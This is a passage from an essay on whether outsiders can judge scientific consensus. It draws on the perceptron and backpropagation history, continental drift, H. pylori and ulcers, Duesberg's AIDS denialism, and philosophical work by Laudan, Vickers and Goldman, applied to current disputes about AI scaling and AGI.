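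With several output units, the hidden unit's correction is the sum over all of them. Each weight then changes in proportion to the signal it carries times the correction of the unit it leads to. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the output is 0.6. The output unit's correction is 0.4 × 0.24, or 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 and a connecting weight of 2 gets a correction of 0.096 × 2 × 0.25, or 0.048. This is positive, so the hidden unit should have been more active, and its incoming weights go up.

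David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published this method for neural networks in 1986. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each developed a similar method by 1985. Paul Werbos had the idea much earlier, as a Harvard student. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky wasn't very interested. Minsky also remembered the idea, and called it "certainly trivial". He said that it learned slowly and that such methods usually got stuck at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Werbos's thesis committee didn't think the idea was enough for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting.

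In *The Backstory of Backpropagation*, the blogger Liu blames the long resistance to the method on this fear of local minima, on bad luck, on the goal of building logic circuits, and on the assumption that neurons either fire or don't. The last is the most troubling for anyone who relies on experts, because Rosenblatt and Widrow also assumed it. Both sides of the dispute shared the faulty premise, so a debate between them was unlikely to expose it.

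Minsky and Papert were partly right about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and Rosenblatt's guarantee doesn't, because backpropagation can fail to find good weights even when they exist. In practice, though, it usually finds weights that are good enough.

Papert doubted the revival. A network in Rumelhart's group had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, and he suggested that the new theories might be "built on quicksand" because nobody had shown that they would work on problems of realistic size. He and Minsky had already written in 1969 that making the early networks bigger and running them for longer usually didn't improve them much. The consensus of the 1970s therefore included nearly the opposite of today's premise that scaling up networks improves them.

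### ImageNet

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when many researchers came to prefer methods with firmer mathematics, such as support vector machines, whose training can't get stuck at a local minimum. The ImageNet contest ended most of the resistance to neural networks. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then used them to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A program's answer counted as an error if none of its five best guesses was right.

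| Year | Entry | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner | Features designed by people | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner | Features designed by people | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up | Features designed by people | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner (AlexNet) | Neural network | 15.3% |
| 2015 | Winner (ResNet) | Neural network | 3.6% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet and trained it by backpropagation. It won the ImageNet contest after the other methods had stopped improving, and within two years almost every entrant was using a neural network. Sceptics found the result hard to dismiss because the contest wasn't designed to favour neural networks, and the best of the other methods had lost on the same photographs.

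### What an outsider could have known

In 1970, anyone who read the last chapter of *Perceptrons* could tell the theorems from the guess, because the book called the guess "intuitive". Block's review also pointed out the difference. An outsider could see that the proofs were about single-layer machines without being able to follow them.

But she couldn't have known that the guess was wrong. The dissenters had only a theorem about one layer and some small demonstrations. In a 1958 demonstration, a simulated perceptron told squares on the left from squares on the right 97 times in 100, but a perceptron of that kind couldn't recognize that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. Newspapers had reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work, and in 1962 he published a list of unsolved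 problems that included training the inner layers. A sensible outsider would have concluded that the question was open, and might still have refused to fund a bigger perceptron. Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known critic, couldn't have helped her, because he dismissed neural networks too.

By 1990 the dissenters had results. LeCun's 1989 network read handwritten digits from American envelopes and misread only about 5% of those it hadn't seen before. This showed that "sterile" was a mistake, but nobody knew whether the method would work on much harder problems. Mathematicians also proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Enthusiasts could misread this theorem as easily as sceptics had misread Minsky and Papert's, because it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

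In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks with up to 12 million weights on a graphics card and got an error rate of 0.35% on a standard set of handwritten digits, a record at the time. Their method was essentially the backpropagation of 1986, with far more computing power and slightly distorted copies of the training images. An outsider who knew this had a good reason to expect more from larger networks, but also some reason for caution, since photographs are much harder to classify than digits and that year's ImageNet winner didn't use a neural network.

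### Whether the hardware excuses the experts

The consensus against neural networks was fairly reasonable as a decision about what to fund in 1970. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, performed about 10 million a second on typical work, so it would have needed about 1,500 years. Nobody had a million labelled digital photographs to train it on. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that building a large machine at the time would have been pointless.

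Papert himself rejected this excuse. He wrote that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". A rough calculation suggests that this was true even of LeCun's digit reader. It had about 65,000 connections, each needing about six operations per example, and it went through 7,291 examples 23 times, for a total of about 6.5 × 10^10 operations. The CDC 7600 could have done these in less than two hours.

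Papert argued that the revival owed more to cultural fashion than to technical progress. But if he was right about the computers, slow hardware can't explain why nobody had a working digit reader in the 1970s. The field mainly lacked a training method, which Werbos had, and people willing to try it. Computers were too slow for an AlexNet, but that was no reason to believe that research on networks with more layers would be fruitless.

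### What kind of precedent it is

Critics of today's consensus can fairly say that some of the best people in AI were wrong about neural networks for at least fifteen years, and that many others stayed doubtful for another twenty-five. The mistake lasted partly because money, students and computers went to the dominant side, which left few people able to discover it, and similar pressures now favour neural networks.

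Defenders of the field can answer that the dissenters won by building systems that worked. Their victory also produced the view that critics now attack. Hinton and LeCun held on to neural networks when doing so was bad for their careers, so their confidence in the general approach came from defending it for years against determined opposition. Most current researchers' confidence hasn't been tested this way, because they entered the field after 2012 and never had to defend neural networks against a stronger rival.

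Both readings are correct, but they apply to different premises. Minsky and Rosenblatt disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine, not about whether it was possible. The episode is therefore a good precedent for the claim that the field is wrong about scaling, but a poor one for the claim that intelligence isn't computation. LeCun and Sutton, who say the field is neglecting a better method, are in roughly Rosenblatt's position, and they will probably have to win as his successors did. Penrose is more like the people who misread *Perceptrons*. Like them, he starts from a sound theorem about what certain machines can't do, and the weak point is the step from that theorem to a much broader conclusion.

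The perceptron is famous because neural networks came back. Nobody has counted the other methods that AI researchers dropped in the 1960s and that never proved useful, so this one case can't show how often an abandoned idea deserves another chance.

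## Challenges to settled science that succeeded, and one that failed

The perceptron dispute was about which method would work, but critics such as Dreyfus and Denning make the bigger charge that a whole field takes a false premise for granted. Geologists once faced a similar charge over whether continents move, as did doctors over the cause of stomach ulcers, and in both cases the challengers were largely right. In 1987 an eminent virologist made one about the cause of AIDS. He was wrong, and his ideas influenced a policy that caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

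### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist and polar explorer, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and bands of rock that end at one coast continue on the other. Wegener compared this to matching the torn edges of a newspaper and finding that the lines of print also run straight across the tear. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile that could hardly have swum an ocean, have been found in both southern Africa and Brazil. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of India, Africa, Australia and South America, which makes sense if those lands then lay together near the South Pole.

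Most geologists thought continents stay where they are. Many explained the matching fossils on separate continents by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. Wegener answered that continents are light rock floating on denser rock, so a land bridge could no more sink than an iceberg can. This was a strong argument because geophysicists already accepted that the continents float.

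His account of the cause was much weaker. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes continents towards the equator and that tides drag them west. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces are far too small. He said that a tidal force strong enough to move a continent would stop the Earth's rotation within a year.

Jeffreys was right about the forces, but he had ruled out only the causes that Wegener proposed. (Rapaport raised a similar objection to Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI, that knowing of no method is different from knowing that none exists.) By 1931 the geologist Arthur Holmes had published a better explanation, that heat from radioactivity makes the rock under the crust circulate slowly and carry the continents along. Few geologists adopted it, because nobody could test it.

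Wegener's one precise prediction was also wrong. He reported measurements that had Greenland moving away from Europe by about 36 metres a year, more than a thousand times the real figure of a couple of centimetres. The philosopher Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, says Wegener's theory was "strikingly unsuccessful" for some thirty years, until other people had modified it heavily.

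Opinion on continental drift varied by country. American geologists were the most hostile, and one reported a colleague's complaint that believing Wegener would mean having to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". Drift had more supporters in South Africa, where geologists studied some of the matching rocks. Alexander du Toit, the best known of them, travelled to South America in 1923 to compare the two sides and came back more convinced. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the missing mechanism can't fully explain the American reaction, because geologists had accepted the ice ages without knowing what caused them. She thinks Americans also disliked that Wegener argued for one theory instead of weighing several.

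New evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which is level at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. The angle of dip therefore records the latitude at which the rock formed:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A dip of 49 degrees, for instance, means a latitude of 30 degrees. In the 1950s, geophysicists used this method to show that India had once been well south of the equator. They also traced where the magnetic pole seemed to have been over time, and rocks from Europe and North America gave two paths of similar shape, about 30 degrees of longitude apart. The paths roughly coincide when the Atlantic is closed. Many geologists remained unconvinced because the measurements were noisy.

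Most geologists accepted continental drift after a prediction about the sea floor proved correct. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, in the same pattern on both sides. (Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.) The stripes should also match the dates of reversals that other researchers had worked out from lava on land. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so where the floor moves outwards at 4.5 centimetres a year, the first boundary should be about 35 kilometres from the ridge on each side. A survey of a Pacific ridge, published in 1966, found the predicted symmetrical pattern. By about 1968 most geologists had changed their minds, though Jeffreys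 still rejected drift when he died in 1989.

So the majority was wrong for about half a century, but for much of that time an outsider had only moderate reason to side with Wegener. Laudan adds that geology was a successful science between 1920 and 1960, although geologists were wrong about the basic mechanisms. They could map rocks and find oil without knowing whether continents move. AI researchers could likewise build useful systems for decades while relying on a false premise about intelligence.

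### The ulcer bacterium

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach acid, and many also blamed stress. They had good reason to blame acid, because ulcers healed when a drug reduced it or a surgeon cut the nerve that stimulates its production. But the ulcers usually came back after patients stopped taking the drug.

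Some nineteenth-century doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. According to the usual story, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer ended interest in that idea in 1954, when he examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs because his stain showed spiral bacteria poorly. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested the story by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had already dropped the idea before Palmer's study, partly because early studies blamed the wrong bacteria and nobody could repeat the results.

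By 1950 many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes, including personality, heredity and anxiety, so the choice wasn't simply between acid and bacteria. The variety of proposed causes made the orthodox view harder to refute, because a doctor who saw an ulcer in a calm patient could attribute it to one of the others.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. In 1982 they grew the organism, now known as *Helicobacter pylori*. They still had only a correlation, and the bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall tried to infect piglets and failed, so in 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria. He became ill, and a biopsy showed gastritis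 (inflammation of the stomach), but he did not develop an ulcer.

Trials of antibiotics gave much better evidence. In a trial Marshall published in 1988, each of 100 patients with duodenal ulcers took either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, which harms the bacteria, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. The trial's best-known result compares patients whose infection cleared up with those whose infection persisted. These two groups might have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't quite a fair test. David Graham's team in Houston and Enno Hentschel's in Vienna then compared patients by their randomly assigned treatment.

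| Trial | Patients | Duodenal ulcer returned, infection cleared or treated | Duodenal ulcer returned, infection not cleared or treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, 1988 | 100 | 21% | 84% |
| Graham, 1992 | 109 | 12% | 95% |
| Hentschel, 1993 | 104 | 8% | 86% |

Graham's 109 patients included some with stomach ulcers, for whom the figures were 13% and 74%. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection.

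In the popular version, the profession stubbornly ignored two outsiders. *Publish or perish*, for example, says of their proposal that "Nobody believed them." *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* also describes great scepticism, but says the idea won acceptance within a few years. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that the story of ostracism is a myth, because researchers took up the hypothesis quickly and accepted it about as fast as the evidence justified.

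The dates mostly support Atwood. The official recommendation came ten years after the main paper, and the first good trial came four years after it. A trial that follows patients for a year after treatment can't be done much faster. Ordinary doctors were slower than researchers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that in 1995 only about 5% of ulcer patients were getting antibiotics.

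The old view was partly right. Acid helps damage the lining. Most people with the bacterium never get an ulcer, and painkillers such as aspirin can cause ulcers in people who don't have it.

### Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had much better credentials than Wegener or Marshall. He was an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. He had helped identify the first known cancer gene, and he joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1986. The next year he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV is harmless. He later blamed AIDS in rich countries on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug against HIV, and AIDS in Africa on malnutrition and ordinary diseases.

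Some of his objections were reasonable in 1987. Researchers could find the virus in only a tiny share of the immune cells it was supposed to destroy, and people usually fell ill years after infection. He also objected that nobody had met Koch's postulates, the traditional criteria for showing that a microbe causes a disease, which include producing the disease by infecting a healthy subject. In the 1990s researchers answered him on each point. They found far more virus in the lymph nodes than in the blood, and worked out that an infected person produces billions of new particles a day, even during the years without symptoms. According to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, accidental infections of laboratory workers and dental patients, along with animal experiments, appeared to satisfy the postulates.

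Stronger evidence came from studies that compared otherwise similar people with and without HIV. A study in Vancouver followed 715 gay men for a median of more than eight years. All 136 cases of AIDS were among the 365 men with HIV, although many of the other 350 used the drugs that Duesberg blamed. In Britain, many people with haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, caught HIV from contaminated clotting factor. Before the epidemic, people with severe haemophilia died at a rate of 8 per 1,000 a year. The rate stayed at 8 in those without HIV, but by 1991–92 it had reached 81 in those with HIV.

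Duesberg blamed the deaths of haemophiliacs on AZT and on impurities in the clotting factor. But uninfected haemophiliacs used clotting factor too, and deaths among the infected had begun to rise before AZT went on sale in 1987. He was partly right about AZT, which is toxic and gave no lasting benefit when taken alone. His theory implied that stronger treatment with such drugs would make things worse. When combinations of drugs came into use in 1996, the US death rate from AIDS fell by almost half in a year, but Duesberg didn't change his mind.

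Some politicians still paid attention to Duesberg after most scientists had stopped. In South Africa, where a fifth of pregnant women had HIV, Thabo Mbeki came across denialist arguments in a newspaper article by a magistrate with no scientific training, according to *A socio-political history of South Africa’s National Health Insurance*. After becoming president in 1999, Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Duesberg served on his advisory panel, according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which stated that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki's government dismissed it, and his health minister promoted special diets and alternative medicines, as *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* describes.

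*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* describes how researchers estimated the harm. They compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated, and estimated that the shortfall led to more than 330,000 lives lost and some 35,000 babies born with HIV. Such figures depend on what one thinks was feasible. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* reports a separate estimate by the economist Nicoli Nattrass that providing the drugs from 1998 would have prevented a further 171,000 infections. Mbeki's government was responsible for the policy, and Duesberg was only one influence on it, but the government relied on his scientific reputation to make the policy respectable.

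### What an outsider could have noticed

| | Wegener, by 1930 | Marshall, by 1988 | Duesberg, by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Respected scientist from another field | Trainee when he began | Leading expert on retroviruses |
| Mechanism | Forces that were far too weak | Infection inflames the lining, details unclear | Drugs and malnutrition |
| New predictions | Greenland moves measurably (wrong by a factor of over 1,000) | Clearing the infection stops ulcers returning (right) | AIDS in drug users without HIV, harm from antiviral drugs (wrong) |
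| Tests of his own | Measurements in Greenland | Swallowed the bacteria, ran a trial | No decisive test |
| Response to bad results | Admitted that the forces were an unsolved problem | Tried another experiment | Explained each result away |

Credentials would have badly misled her, because Duesberg, the most eminent of the three, was wrong. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* adds that he had never worked with HIV. That makes his eminence a little less impressive, but credentials are still a poor guide, since Wegener was right and had never worked as a geologist.

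Judging the challenges by their proposed mechanisms wouldn't have helped much either. Duesberg's sounded plausible, because heavy drug use and malnutrition do damage health, while Wegener's was hopeless. A missing or faulty mechanism is a good reason to doubt a claim, but strong evidence that something happens can outweigh that doubt.

Predictions and tests were better guides. Marshall correctly predicted what would happen if a doctor got rid of the bacteria. Duesberg's theory implied that gay men who took drugs would get AIDS with or without the virus, but those without the virus didn't. An outsider had to wait for these results, though. In 1985 she would have had little reason to believe Marshall over any other doctor with a striking correlation, and in 1987 some of Duesberg's questions had no good answers yet.

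Wegener's theory of continental drift was true, but an outsider who judged it by its predictions alone would have rejected it in 1930. By then his best-known prediction looked doubtful and his proposed mechanism had failed. He handled objections better. In the last edition of his book, he conceded that the Newton of drift theory, who would explain what moved the continents, had not yet appeared. He also had a puzzle his opponents couldn't solve. The fossils required a past connection between the continents, but the physics of floating rock ruled out a land bridge that had since sunk. The sensible verdict in 1930 was that the question was open, and some geologists in Europe and South Africa said so.

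### Why famous reversals are a biased sample

Wegener, Marshall and Duesberg are all famous, so two successes out of three don't show how often challengers win. Suppose ten out of 1,000 serious challenges to settled views had succeeded. Writers would retell all ten successes because they make good stories, along with perhaps ten failures that did great harm. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think challengers win half the time, when they win one time in a hundred.

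Browne and Kavanagh, in *You're probably not Galileo*, make the same point about people who compare themselves with great dissenters. They accept that Marshall overturned a consensus, but say that figures like Galileo and Pasteur appear once in a generation, while cranks are numerous. This is a guess, though it is hard to believe that great dissenters outnumber cranks.

One of their own examples shows why it is better to judge a contrarian's claims one at a time. They criticize two podcasters who promoted the drug ivermectin for COVID-19, warned against the vaccines, and thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory. Large trials found that ivermectin didn't help and that the vaccines prevented many serious cases. But the origin of the virus is still disputed, and in January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory was the more likely source.

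Radomski and colleagues think scientists quite rarely abandon or ignore a hypothesis that later proves better than its rivals. Their most prominent examples are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. They say a field usually splits over such a hypothesis rather than rejecting it outright. The argument about scaling in AI fits this pattern rather well.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a count of known reversals leaves out settled views that are false but that no one has refuted yet. The count is therefore only a minimum for how often consensus fails.

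### Laudan's pessimistic induction

Laudan's 1981 paper is the usual source for a much gloomier estimate. Many philosophers argue that science works so well because its theories are at least roughly true. Otherwise, they say, its success would be a miracle. Laudan replied with a list of theories that worked well even though they described things that don't exist. Chemists explained burning with phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. Physicists explained heat with a fluid called caloric, and light with waves in an ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects are real, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose objects aren't.

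Other philosophers turned this into an argument called the pessimistic induction, which holds that because most successful past theories turned out to be false, most of today's are probably false too. If that is right, the premises of AI research are probably false, and a critic hardly needs a separate argument against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes two serious flaws in the induction. First, nobody knows how to count theories. Laudan's list, for instance, includes the optical ether and the electromagnetic ether as separate entries, and he gives no source for his six-to-one ratio. Second, the argument doesn't account for differences in evidence. Hardly anyone would say that ancient Greek doctors had as much evidence for the four humours as doctors now have for germ theory.

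Laudan also chose his examples to make a point, so they are another biased sample. In 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a reference work on the history of science and found that scientists had abandoned only about 15% of them. That figure is probably too low, because reference works leave out many forgotten theories and scientists may yet abandon some of the accepted ones. *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016) reports searches of large databases of scholarly writing, and the results also fit badly with the idea that the history of science consists mostly of abandoned theories.

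Part of a theory can remain correct even if its picture of the world is wrong. Augustin Fresnel believed in the ether when he worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Physicists later replaced his ether with electromagnetic fields but kept his equations. The results of AI research could hold up in the same way. Even if the behavioural premise is false and benchmark scores don't measure intelligence, the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis will still be valid.

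A pessimistic induction may also be more convincing for one field than for the whole of science. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* makes such a case for medicine, based on recent criticism of how reliable medical research is. A similar case could be made for AI, where hand-written rules were once the dominant method and most of the field's leaders dismissed the method that replaced those rules. This history is some reason to doubt that today's methods are final, but a weak one, because two or three changes of method are a tiny sample. It also gives no reason to doubt the computational premise, which AI researchers held throughout those changes.

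### Vickers's test for lasting agreement

The philosopher Peter Vickers thinks that one can pick out the scientific claims that will last. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a standard with two parts:

- At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call the claim a scientific fact.
- Those scientists form a large, international and diverse community.

He says that nobody has ever overturned a scientific claim that met this standard. His examples of claims that meet it include that the Sun is a star and that smoking causes cancer.

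Vickers's best evidence in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* comes from cases where scientists agreed about something they couldn't see, and instruments built later confirmed it. His examples include the double helix of DNA, the ring shape of the benzene molecule, and continental drift, which geologists can now measure as it happens. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that agreement is only groupthink, since groupthink wouldn't make the later observations match the consensus.

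Vickers argues that the belief in fixed continents never met his standard, because some geologists always disagreed, particularly outside the United States, and the American community wasn't diverse enough. The belief that bacteria couldn't live in a healthy stomach is a harder case for him. Radomski and colleagues found that researchers kept believing this even when they saw bacteria there. Nobody polled gastroenterologists in 1960, so it is hard to say whether 95% of them would have called it a fact.

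Vickers can also defend his claim too easily. He doesn't say exactly what counts as diversity of perspective, and he dismisses nineteenth-century physics as a counterexample partly because about 99% of physicists were men. It isn't obvious that a more equal mix of men and women would have discovered relativity sooner. If one can always find some lack of diversity after a consensus fails, no failure will count against the standard. A perfect record is also less informative when it covers few cases. If someone checked 60 independent claims and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

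Oreskes, who defends trust in science, goes to the other extreme and says that scientific truths are "perishable". Vickers is more convincing about simple claims. It is hard to imagine a discovery that could now show that smoking doesn't cause cancer, for example. But the deep theories that explain such facts have changed much more often, and Oreskes is more convincing about those.

The main premises of AI research fall well short of Vickers's standard. Most respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey doubted the scaling premise. Very few researchers call AGI impossible, but that doesn't mean they consider the computational premise an established fact. A defender of AI research therefore can't dismiss Denning or Penrose the way a virologist can dismiss Duesberg. If the critics turned out to be right, they wouldn't be overturning settled science.

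### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. If so, a field's agreement may partly reflect who is still alive. Earlier studies had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for the effect in everyday research instead.

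They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Using a computer program that compares the content of papers, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these stars had worked. They matched these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, and compared how the number of papers changed after each death. They left out the stars' own papers so the deaths couldn't reduce the count directly.

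The number of papers by people who had collaborated with the star scientist who died fell by 20.7%, relative to the comparison subfields. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years this rise had fully made up for the fall. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations, and there was no increase for those in the bottom quarter. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They wrote about its central topics, but drew more on recent ideas and on research from outside it.

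The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a panel that awards government grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. As evidence, they found that outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one. The rise was also smaller where many of the star's collaborators held influential positions, though that evidence is less certain.

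This supports the critics' suspicion that eminent people can narrow the range of ideas a field explores, even unintentionally. It is much weaker evidence that such fields rest on false premises. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers radically disrupted their subfields, and the newcomers' ideas often joined the old ones instead of replacing them. The 8.6% effect is also smaller than we would expect if a few leaders were holding back the truth.

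The researchers warn against applying their results to sciences that are organized differently. One relevant difference between AI and the life sciences is that two of AI's most eminent researchers, LeCun and Sutton, are among those challenging the dominant approach. A young researcher who doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI can therefore find eminent allies without waiting for the field's leaders to die.

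## How a person outside the field can test the claim

It is fairly easy to say now that Marshall had good evidence and Duesberg didn't. A novice choosing between AI experts today doesn't know which side will prove right, and she may not be able to follow the technical arguments. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she can still use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the rivals, the rivals' interests, and their track records.

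### Goldman's five sources

**Arguments.** A novice can rarely judge a technical argument directly, because it depends mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only a specialist can assess. But she can watch a debate and notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign that the first expert knows more, but warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. The dispute about AI is easier to follow than most, because several critics argue in ordinary language. Without knowing any machine learning, a novice can check whether Denning uses "encoded" in the same sense throughout.

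The value of agreement among experts depends on how independent they are, and Levy points out that judging their independence also takes expertise. Scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. How much reliance is too much varies by field. Climate contrarians also accuse climate scientists of groupthink, so the accusation alone proves nothing about AI researchers.

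**Appraisals.** Degrees, jobs and prizes reflect other experts' appraisals. Goldman assumes that examiners pass students who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental, so a doctorate in machine learning is no evidence for a premise that all the examiners take for granted. Good credentials don't guarantee good advice either. *Misplaced trust in expertise* distinguishes fake experts, who lack competence, from "rogue" experts, who have it but give unreliable advice. It also describes "epistemic trespassers", who speak with authority about someone else's subject. In the dispute about AI, it is hard to say who is trespassing. Whether a computer can do everything a brain does is partly a question for philosophers and physicists, so an engineer who answers it may be as far outside their own field as a philosopher who predicts next year's models.

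**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies choose to study their more promising drugs. A novice can often find out who pays an expert, but a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, is much harder to detect. In AI, people on both sides have money or reputations at stake.

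Goldman thinks **track records** may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't grade answers she doesn't understand, but anyone can check some expert claims later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it happens. Some successes are also too unlikely to be luck, such as landing on the Moon, which can fail in countless ways. By this standard, AI engineers clearly know how to build systems that do difficult things. That doesn't show they know when AGI will arrive, because nobody has a track record of predicting it.

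In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes fields in which only an expert can evaluate another expert, and which have no link to a field with a test that outsiders can use. The philosophy of mind may be one of these cognitive islands, but machine learning isn't, because anyone can see whether a program runs.

Even perfect information about track records can mislead. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who each toss the same biased coin, try to estimate its bias, and can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far. When the scientists also considered the opinions of those with the best records, the group became less accurate than when they all worked alone, and worse at recognizing its most accurate members. The early leaders were often just lucky, but others moved towards their opinions, and soon everyone's predictions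 were too similar for the records to distinguish good judges from bad ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting one another.

Nobody has 50 scored predictions about AGI. If 64 commentators answered six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one would get all six right and would probably become well known for it.

Levy concludes that philosophers should give up trying to solve the novice's problem with lists like Goldman's. He thinks people can use such criteria only to extend trust they already have, so someone who trusts the wrong people will apply them badly. This is a good objection to using the five sources as a formula. It has less force against exoteric results, because whether a predicted eclipse happens doesn't depend on whom the novice trusts.

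### Two questions about a whole field

Goldman's sources are for choosing between experts. *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, instead suggests two questions for judging a field's mainstream opinion.

The first question is whether the field has problems that are both interesting and doable. If it does, able people can make progress honestly. If it doesn't, they will probably keep producing work that only looks like science rather than admit this and change careers. The second question is whether people have ideological or financial reasons to favor one answer. The post treats this as the more serious danger, and gives macroeconomics as the clearest example of a field with both problems. It describes historical linguistics as an exception to the first pattern, because linguists don't know how to date the oldest language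 families but still reject unsound methods of doing so.

The cases in the previous section are a rough test of these questions. Geologists in 1930 had plenty of doable problems, and hardly anyone stood to gain from denying that continents move. A novice using the questions would have trusted the geologists, but most of them were wrong about continental drift. AIDS research in the 1990s involved large drug profits and bitter politics, so she would have been suspicious of the researchers, even though they were right. She can use the questions to decide how carefully to check a consensus, but not to determine whether it is false.

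Climate science, one of the post's own examples, shows the same thing. The post treats the field as suspect for ideological reasons and says that contrarians deserve a hearing. A commenter replied that he had once had similar doubts, so he used his knowledge of physics to investigate four of the sceptics' favourite arguments, including the claim that natural causes explain the recent warming. He reported that the academic researchers had by far the stronger case.

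For AI, the answers depend on the premise. Researchers who work on scaling have many doable problems, though one answer attracts a great deal of money. Hardly anyone can think of a doable experiment on whether intelligence is computation, and a yes attracts the same money. So the computational premise looks worse by these standards. But Turing and Putnam defended it long before there was any money in it, and a novice can read their arguments.

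### When incentives leave a mistake in place

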